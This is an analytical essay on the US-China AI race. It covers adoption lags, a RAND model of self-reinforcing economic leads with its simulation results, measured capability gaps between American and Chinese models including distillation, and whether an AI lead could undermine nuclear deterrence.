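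The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges people who want to race to say what the United States would do next if it got AGI a year or two before China. Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the time to build overwhelming military power. Someone who doesn't want to threaten or attack China needs a different answer, or the lead will run out.

*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, published by RAND researchers Kahl and Mitre in July 2025, lists five races between the United States and China. The countries compete to innovate, to integrate AI into their national security organisations, to integrate it into their economies while managing the disruption, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country could win the race to innovate and lose the other three. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries would do better to avoid.

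Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, discusses these races and Ding's distinction between a sprint to advanced AI and the marathon of putting it to use. Jackson, also at RAND, argues that accidents will be a normal part of using AI, so what matters is the net benefit after subtracting the harm they do. Suppose the leader gains 10 units a year from AI but loses 4 to accidents and misuse, while a more careful follower starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 1. The follower's total catches up six years after the leader started, and then pulls ahead. This arithmetic assumes that the benefits don't compound. If the leader could reinvest its early gains in better AI, the two-year head start would be worth much more.

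### China's AI Plus plan

China's stated policy is closer to Ding's advice than America's is. In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and government. The plan's targets are for new AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These are hard to interpret, because a phone with an AI assistant and a factory rebuilt around AI could both count towards them. The plan is also little more than a year old, and on Ding's account it would take far longer to affect productivity.

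CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* contrasts the two countries' investments. The United States has put historic sums into frontier AI because it expects large, imminent productivity gains. China is investing more narrowly in manufacturing and consumer products, partly to avoid the risk of a bubble, and relies on fierce competition to spread the gains. It also backs open-source AI, which helps its own firms but also benefits foreign ones.

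Analysts mostly agree that AGI has not been Beijing's main goal. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. Experts in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also thought China put more weight on spreading AI through existing industries, and they warned against treating the contest as a symmetric race. Stokes, writing for CNAS, is less sure that this will last. He finds mixed motives, with AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing, although it doesn't guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley.

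Intentions are hard to infer from the plan itself. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers have taken a different path partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy. A country short of advanced chips would have good reason to emphasise adoption whatever it thought about AGI. It might behave differently if it had more chips, or if it came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

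Ding doesn't expect China to win the contest over adoption. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarises an earlier paper of his, which argues that China does much worse at spreading new technology than people usually assume. In the book he points to America's larger base of software engineers and its firms' greater use of digital technology. He thinks the United States is well placed to win but is distracted by trying to keep its best inventions from leaking to China.

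Kang draws the opposite conclusion from some of Ding's own evidence. Ding reports that rising productivity accounted for 78% of China's economic growth between 1978 and 2007. Kang argues that a country that got so much growth from using its resources better may be good at absorbing technology. But much of that period's growth came from market reforms and catching up with methods already common abroad, so it may be weak evidence of how fast China can absorb a technology that is new to everyone.

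### Whether AGI would do the adopting itself

The delays in Ding's history came mostly from people. Engineers had to learn about electricity, managers had to rearrange their factories, and captains had to accept orders by radio. AGI can by definition do most cognitive work, so unlike an electric motor, it could write the software, plan the new factory and train the staff. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique in that its ability to replace workers and copy itself could become the main driver of its spread.

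This would undermine the part of the theory that Ding considers most important. If a firm could rent a thousand competent AI engineers for an afternoon, a country's supply of engineering graduates would matter much less, and the computing power to run those AI engineers would matter much more. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the American share of the world's AI cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%. The country that led in inventing AGI might then lead in adopting it too, because both would depend on computing power.

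Countries such as India, Japan and the members of the European Union hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, says they may never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs huge amounts of computing power.

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* simulates an economy from 2025 to 2045 in which AI agents act on their own and replicate themselves, and compares it with one in which narrow AI tools help people work. The economy with agents grows an average of 3.8 percentage points faster per year (the median is 2.6) and ends up about 3.6 times as large. But the simulation assumes successful deployment with no major transition costs or policy constraints, and Ding argues that such costs decide who wins.

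So far, firms have been slow to use AI agents. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of companies around the world that already use AI. Almost a quarter made at least moderate use of agents, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them. The share of all companies making such use of agents must be lower. The survey is at least several months old, and agents have improved since, but the technology is advancing much faster than its use, as Ding would predict.

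Adoption was much faster at Anthropic, where AI took over about a quarter of research and development within five months. Conditions there are close to the best possible for adoption, since the company builds the AI, does nearly all its work on computers and doesn't need to persuade its staff that the product is useful. The lag can be very short when those conditions hold, but a hospital or a shipyard meets few of them.

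The evidence from armed forces is also mixed. The US military was using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran by early 2026, within about three years of the model's first release, whereas radio took 12 years to go from Hertz's laboratory to the British fleet. But Ding and Dafoe's standard for wide adoption requires more than one use in one war. The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time over the use of the company's AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Segal, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it. A more capable model would not have settled the dispute, which was about who decides how the military may use AI, much as the US Navy's trouble with radio was about who commanded a ship.

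AGI would therefore shorten some delays far more than others. It could quickly supply the skills that Russia lacked in 1914. Building power stations and robots would take longer. Binder's estimate of about four years to double electricity generation already assumes that AI can do people's work. Governments and managers could refuse to hand over authority for as long as they liked, though a frightened government might hand it over quickly.

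Whether the first state with AGI could gain a lasting lead depends on how long adoption takes compared with the time before its rival has AGI too. If adoption took five years and the rival was one year behind, the rival would start when the leader was only a fifth of the way through, and either state could still win Ding's marathon. With the same one-year gap, the leader could finish before the rival began if adoption took six months.

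## Whether an early lead grows or fades

If a rival gets AGI while the leader is still adopting it, the leader may still be ahead, and its lead could then grow or fade. The most explicit model of this question is in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The lead's direction matters more than its size, so a 20% lead could qualify if it is bound to keep growing, while a twofold lead that is shrinking would not.

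### Four gaps and the loops between them

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

| Gap | What it compares | What widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (x) | How productive each unit of human or AI labour is | Experience from using AI, and possibly AI research done by AI |
| Deployment (z) | How much AI labour the economy uses | Better technology |
| Hardware (h) | Chips, data centres and energy for running AI | Higher income |
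| Capital (k) | Other machines and buildings per person | Higher productivity |

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person, y, combines three of them:

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

The 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. If investment responds quickly and both blocs pay the same for capital, k rises to match x + z, and the income gap is also x + z. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes years to get that large.

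Three feedback loops can widen a lead. In an intelligence explosion, the technology gap widens by itself. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, better technology leads to wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the technology. In the third loop, the leader invests its extra income in hardware, which lets it deploy more AI, learn more and earn more. Copying, saturated markets and investment by the follower counteract these loops.

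A shortage of hardware can also hold the leader back. If its lead in deployment outgrows its lead in hardware, deployment slows, and the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

### When the technology and deployment loop is unstable

Once the head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations describe how the technology and deployment gaps change:

dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

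dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

Here λ₁ is the rate at which the technology gap would grow or shrink by itself. It is negative if copying closes the gap, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. λ₂ is the same thing for deployment. β measures how much deployment improves technology, and ρ how much better technology increases deployment. The gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

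λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

For an early lead to fade, the gaps must on balance tend to shrink when left alone, and the product of their two rates of shrinkage must be larger than the product of the two effects by which the gaps reinforce each other. If either condition fails, even a small lead will grow. A leader can therefore extend its lead without an intelligence explosion if it learns from deployment faster than its rival can copy it.

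For example, suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. The leader starts with a gap of 0.25 in both technology and deployment, which puts it 28% ahead in each. With fast investment, its income is 65% higher than the follower's. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead fades because their product, 0.01, is less than 0.04. If they are both 0.3, the lead grows because their product, 0.09, is more than 0.04.

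| Year | Income ratio when β = ρ = 0.1 | Income ratio when β = ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 40 |

The gaps shrink at 10% a year in the first case and grow at 10% a year in the second. The ratio in the last column rises much faster than 10% a year because the gaps are logarithms. It would pass 100 after a little over 22 years.

When hardware is scarce, the investment loop matters more. With fast investment, it can make a lead grow if:

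βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

λ₃ is the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself, and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. Sytsma lets μ range from 0.003, which corresponds to spending about 0.3% of GDP on AI infrastructure, to 0.1, which corresponds to a wartime effort of 10%. Suppose λ₁ is −0.1, λ₃ is −0.2 and β is 0.5. At the wartime level, the left side is 0.05 and the right side 0.01, so the lead grows. At the lower level they are 0.0015 and about 0.02, so it fades. A shortage of chips that slows the leader at first could therefore protect it later, because the follower would be too poor to buy as many.

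### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the real values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 contests, each lasting 20 years. The contests covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with either fast or slow investment. During the head start, the leader pulled ahead in technology, deployment and hardware at random rates. At the highest rate, a two-year head start would give it about a sevenfold lead in any one of these before any feedback.

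About a fifth of the runs converged. The others diverged, but many did so very slowly. Sytsma therefore counted separately the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The share of runs that got there depended on the head start and on how quickly investment responded:

| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
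|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In the divergent runs that did not reach this mark, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged, because stability depends on the strength of the feedback, not the size of the initial lead.

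Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, which in the model means that λ₁ was positive. In 80 of the others, the gap came from investment in hardware, and in only two did it come from the development flywheel alone. The flywheel's condition is easy to meet within Sytsma's ranges, since λ₁λ₂ is at most about 0.11 when λ₁ is negative, whereas βρ averages 0.25. But the leader's deployment usually hit a hardware limit, after which investment became the main source of growth.

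In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

### Intervening late

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still avert a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and to the supply chains it needs to expand. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

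| Policy | Averted with an intelligence explosion | Averted without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

"Averted" is a low bar, since the follower would count as successful even if the leader ended up 90 times as rich. The 93% figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

The 12% depends heavily on how strong Sytsma assumed the policy to be. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, but λ₁ can be as high as 0.5. The policy can therefore end self-reinforcing progress only if λ₁ started below 0.06. A policy that disrupted the leader's research more severely would be more effective. It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could cut the leader off from its own suppliers.

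Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if the follower started early. In the other runs, forcefulness seems to matter at least as much as timing. Strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, but when started at a fivefold gap, it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

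### What the figures rest on

Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive value means that progress reinforces itself, so about 62% of the runs assumed this from the start. Within Sytsma's other ranges, a positive λ₁ always makes the technology and deployment loop unstable. Stability requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed βρ, which is impossible when λ₁ is positive because λ₂ is always negative. Much the same happens when hardware is scarce.

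The shares are therefore weak evidence of how likely a decisive economic advantage is, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. They are more useful when split by the sign of λ₁. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5%) did, and a little over half converged. Someone who accepted the rest of the model would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13% if they gave self-reinforcing progress a 10% chance, and at about 70% if they gave it a 90% chance.

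The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a rough calculation based on estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast for the leader alone, that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after rivals copy the leader. The extra speed is three times the current pace, so the limit is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53.

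That figure measures how much faster the leader's technology would improve, so it would be more natural to add it to the gap each year. The model instead multiplies it by the existing gap, which makes small gaps grow more slowly and large ones much faster. At 0.5, a 28% lead in technology would become a ratio more than 2,000 digits long within 20 years, even without the other loops. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the lead would level off at a very large size. Adding 0.5 each year would also produce a hundredfold lead in technology within nine years, so the top of the range is extreme with either method.

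The model also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, but that deployment adds less to output while people's work still matters. Sytsma expects this shortfall to disappear as AI takes over more of the work. But that happens only if AI and human labour are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1. Suppose AI already supplies ten times as much labour as people do. If σ is 2, another 1% of AI labour raises total effective labour by about 0.76%. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for substitution between tasks, it adds less than 0.005%, because human work is the bottleneck.

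The model has no third countries, so the follower can't find allies and the leader can't lose any. It also leaves out war and sabotage, so the follower gets relatively poorer, for a decade or more in a typical run, without using force to stop it. Sytsma's essay warns that the results are about income, not military or geopolitical power.

In every run, the same bloc starts ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. The real positions of the United States and China are more mixed. According to CSIS, China had about 2.03 million working factory robots in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States, and it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Most of those robots don't run on advanced AI, so they are only a rough guide to how widely China could deploy it.

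The result can be very different if one country leads in technology and its rival leads in deployment. In the unstable example, where β and ρ are both 0.3, a country with a 28% lead in technology would lose it after about two and a half years to a rival with a 49% lead in deployment. The rival would then be ahead in both, and its lead would keep growing. This is close to what Ding would predict. The feedback that could entrench the first country with AGI would instead entrench its rival.

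### The gap between American and Chinese models

The technology gap is the easiest of the four to measure, because testers can give American and Chinese models the same tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which another Chinese company released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

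By other measures, the gap looks small. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' top models, citing Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3%.

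Small differences in scores can hide large differences in ability, especially when many of the tests have become easy. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98% on a set of competition maths problems, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95%. But on translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. CAISI keeps the translation test private so that companies can't train on it.

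CAISI combines its test results into a single scale by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With that gap, the American model's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

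The choice of tests can also change the estimated lag in months. V4 looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Release timing also affects the estimate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. Comparing it with the next American model above it gives a different answer from comparing it with the next one below, so scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines to both countries' models.

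The gap in Sytsma's sense can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If the whole American frontier were now moving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, seven months would contain as much progress as 14 used to. The ratio in Davidson's equation rises for the same reason. CFR suggests that the real gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. These comparisons also mostly leave out unreleased models.

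The record since 2023 is too short and noisy to show whether λ₁ is positive or negative. Over three years, copying would shrink the technology gap by about a third if λ₁ were −0.14, and the gap would grow by about a third if λ₁ were 0.1. The lag has varied between 4 and 14 months, so either change could easily go unnoticed. Even if λ₁ is negative now, an intelligence explosion might make it positive once AI could do most of the research.

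A fairly steady lag could also mean that American companies make discoveries about as fast as Chinese companies copy them. Sytsma's head start lasts at most two years. If the leader instead added a fixed amount φ to the technology gap every year, with a negative λ₁ and no help from deployment, the gap would settle at φ divided by the rate of copying. Halving the rate of copying would then double the gap, even without self-reinforcing feedback.

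### Copying through open weights and distillation

Much of this copying is possible because companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and adapt the model. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. If a leading Chinese company publishes its weights, other countries can stay within months of the frontier without training a large model of their own. They still need chips and electricity to run the published model, so open weights do much less to close the hardware gap.

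Developers can also distil closed models by training other models on their answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which shows that distillation has spread from academic experiments into industry. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

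Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

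If distillation passes on only the skills that appear in the copied answers, a follower could catch up in some fields and stay behind in others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July, was far below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. But another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was only about four months behind in cyber, less than its overall lag of six months.

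By late November 2026, American measures had made it harder for Chinese companies both to copy American models and to train their own. OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards against distillation, and a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing anonymous sources, reports that the safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months.

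A nine-month lag would be well within the range since 2023. It would also be expected if the new restrictions had only slowed copying and there were no feedback. Evidence of an intelligence explosion would be a capability gap that kept widening at an increasing rate after the restrictions had taken full effect. Chinese companies are also adapting. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size.

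## Whether any lead can overcome nuclear deterrence

Sytsma's hundredfold gap is in income per person, and a gap nearly that large already exists between the United States and North Korea. The United States has an economy almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and about 14 times as many people, so its income per person is roughly 70 times as high. Yet it has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) use this comparison in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* to argue that even a huge lead in AI would not let one nuclear power dictate to another.

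North Korea is imperfect evidence for nuclear deterrence, because it also survived for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, protected by China and by artillery that could hit Seoul. The case for deterrence therefore needs a supporting argument as well as this example.

### What nuclear weapons changed

James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues starts from a point made by the economist Thomas Schelling. A state used to have to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the most harm on the enemy's population. With nuclear weapons, it can destroy the enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. The relative size of armies and economies, which used to determine whether a country could defend itself, therefore matters much less.

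Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. A government facing invasion cares a great deal, which makes its threats believable, but in a dispute over a distant island it may care no more than the state leading in AGI does.

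Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state conquer a country without nuclear weapons, or take marginal territory from one that has them. He doubts that it would let anyone invade a nuclear power or overthrow its government. To do so, the leading state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real enemy. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds. This seems right about the strike as a whole but less so about its parts. A navy could follow a rival's submarines for a year and see how often it lost track of them. But it couldn't find out whether every part of the strike would work on the same day against an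 enemy that had kept some countermeasures secret.

The defender can also change how it delivers its weapons. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defence, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon adds, countries could move them into lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or China's Lake Qinghai. Lake Qinghai would be a poor choice, though, because it is only about 30 metres deep.

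### Fearon's threats and responses

Fearon sets out part of the argument as an exchange between someone who imagines what AGI might do and someone who answers:

| What AGI might do | Fearon's response |
|---|---|
| Take control of a rival's nuclear command network | Isolate the network from all others |
| Get past the isolation by brainwashing or blackmailing the people who run it, or the country's leaders | Perhaps nothing, though nuclear weapons might then be a minor worry |
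| Build a perfect missile shield | Smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's country, perhaps along with illegal drugs |
| Detect all the smuggling | "That would really be something" |

Isolating a network and smuggling a bomb are real countermeasures, and an engineer or a customs officer could estimate how well they might work. Fearon concedes the point about brainwashing. His last response is only a joke, where his argument most needs an answer. A very rich state with good AI could inspect far more of its imports than any country does today.

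The comparison with drugs is also weak. Drug smugglers can tolerate losing many shipments, but a government whose nuclear device was found in a foreign port might face war. And a hidden bomb deters other states only if they know or suspect that it exists, in which case they will look for it.

Fearon replies that the imaginary opponent is making up the rules as they go, and he calls the exchange "AGI Calvinball" after a comic-strip game played that way. If AGI can do anything, no policy could protect anyone from it. He therefore looks for limits on any intelligence, however great. An AGI can't break the laws of physics, know which way a general's coin will land in a locked room, or predict events that depend on vast amounts of missing information. It would also have to get large numbers of people to change how they work.

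These limits are sensible, but they don't rule out tracking a few hundred launchers and submarines. Fearon also makes assumptions of his own about the defence. He says he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make a nuclear command network's radio links impenetrable, which is a guess about future technology much like his opponent's. The two sides disagree mostly about what would be affordable, and how soon.

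### Finding everything at once

Edward Geist of RAND looked for a firmer limit in the theory of computation. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that more data and better computers will not make a rival's nuclear forces visible enough to destroy. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) summarises two reasons.

Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies lie. To decide what to ignore, the attacker needs a theory about which sources to trust, but can't get one from the data without relying on sources that may also be wrong. The other problem is computational complexity, meaning how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Each new sensor rules out some of them but makes the calculation longer. Geist argues that the work can grow faster than anyone can add computers,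 so the answer could come too late for a strike planner to use.

Lin admires the book but points out that the complexity result covers only the worst case. Real oceans and road networks may be easier. An approximate answer may also take far less computing. That would often be good enough for a general on a battlefield, but less useful to a government that had to find every submarine.

An approximate location might be enough to attack a mobile launcher, though. Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that most public models assume the attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. If a launcher drives at 60 km/h and the attacker last saw it 30 minutes before the warheads land, it could be anywhere within 30 km of that sighting, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the last sighting was five minutes before impact, the area shrinks to about 79 square kilometres.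 Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples either area, so the defender can offset some of the attacker's gains in tracking by driving faster.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani list other cheap countermeasures, including nets over roads, decoy vehicles, jamming and sending fewer radio signals. None of these requires AI as good as the leading state's. Command systems also have backups. Some bunkers lie 700 metres down in solid rock, and British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

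Confident predictions that sensors would soon detect everything are not new. Lin cites a 1996 prediction by the head of the US Air Force that by about 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That has not happened, although he was not taking AGI into account.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the possibility of a sudden change more seriously than Fearon does. On the podcast, Winter-Levy said the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals adapt. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. If AI suddenly read them all, a rival would see no change and might not know that it needed more decoys. Most of Fearon's countermeasures work only if the defender sees the danger in time. A partial precedent is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines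 from the 1960s to the 1980s, which was better than people commonly realise but never good enough for a disarming strike.

### How many of 300 warheads would arrive

Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear warheads. The leader destroys a share d of them before launch and intercepts a share i of the rest. The number that arrive is:

300 × (1 − d) × (1 − i)

| Destroyed before launch | None intercepted | 50% intercepted | 90% intercepted | 99% intercepted |
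|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 150 | 30 | 3 |
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 30 | 15 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

If the leader stops 99% of the warheads by either method, three arrive on average, enough to devastate three cities. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none arrive is only about 5%. The leader would have to stop about 99.98% of the warheads to raise that chance to 95%.

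In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel as a sign of what superior missile defence can do, because the defenders stopped "99%" of some 300 missiles. But many of the 300 were slow drones and, more importantly, the few weapons that got through carried conventional explosives. If those few had carried nuclear warheads, the attack would have been a national catastrophe.

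The averages can also mislead because each submarine carries many warheads. Suppose the 300 warheads are split evenly among three submarines, and the leader has a 99% chance of sinking each one before it fires. The average number surviving is still three, but there is a 97% chance that none survive and a 3% chance that at least 100 do. A president might reasonably refuse to try the plan even if told it had a 97% chance of success.

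The table doesn't mark the point where deterrence fails. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that if even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so great that destroying the other 90% would hardly matter. American policy has long followed a different view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, an AI lead could make American threats more believable well before it made a disarming strike safe. A government's choice between these views would depend on what it wanted and how much it was willing to lose.

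### Whether partial advances could add up

The table also supports the best argument against Fearon, which is that the leading state might combine several imperfect defences. Two defences that each stop 90% of warheads together stop 99%. If each stops 99%, there is about a 97% chance that no warhead arrives. This would work only if the same mistake or trick didn't defeat all the defences.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes that a state trying to disarm a nuclear rival has to prevent it from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks all of this has been out of reach because of cost rather than physics. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and building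 military hardware tenfold, and a state with a large lead could then pursue several very large projects at once.

Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, laser satellites would look below it, and underwater drones would follow whatever they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors would be stationed in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce the deaths from an attack to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In the earlier essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says a decisive strategic advantage would require disabling every other state's arsenal at the same time, since disarming China alone would leave Russia's missiles in place.

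The tenfold saving is doubtful. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their budgets on research and development, 21% to 22% on administration and sales, and 31% to 51% on production. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of today's level. A tenfold saving therefore requires much cheaper production too. Pimpale points out that some satellite parts sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components, so production costs may have room to fall. Binder's automated factories could provide the rest of the saving, but Pimpale's forecast does not assume progress in robotics.

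### Interceptors and economic scale

Economic growth could matter most for deterrence through missile defence. Pimpale explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of one more missile with the cost of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. If AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender seems to gain the advantage.

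However, the leader would need many interceptors in orbit for each missile it wanted to stop. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of a system like Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration wants to build. It found that 7,800 orbiting interceptors could engage only 10 targets at once, or 780 interceptors per target (TWZ, *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*). Even at Pimpale's lower price, the leader would pay $78 million to counter each $1 million missile.

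Wright (2026) explains in *Space-based Missile Defense* why the number is so large. The best time to hit a missile is while its engines are burning, before it releases several warheads and a cloud of decoys. A modern solid-fuel missile burns for about three minutes, so the interceptor has to be close by. But satellites in low orbit circle the earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach the missile in time.

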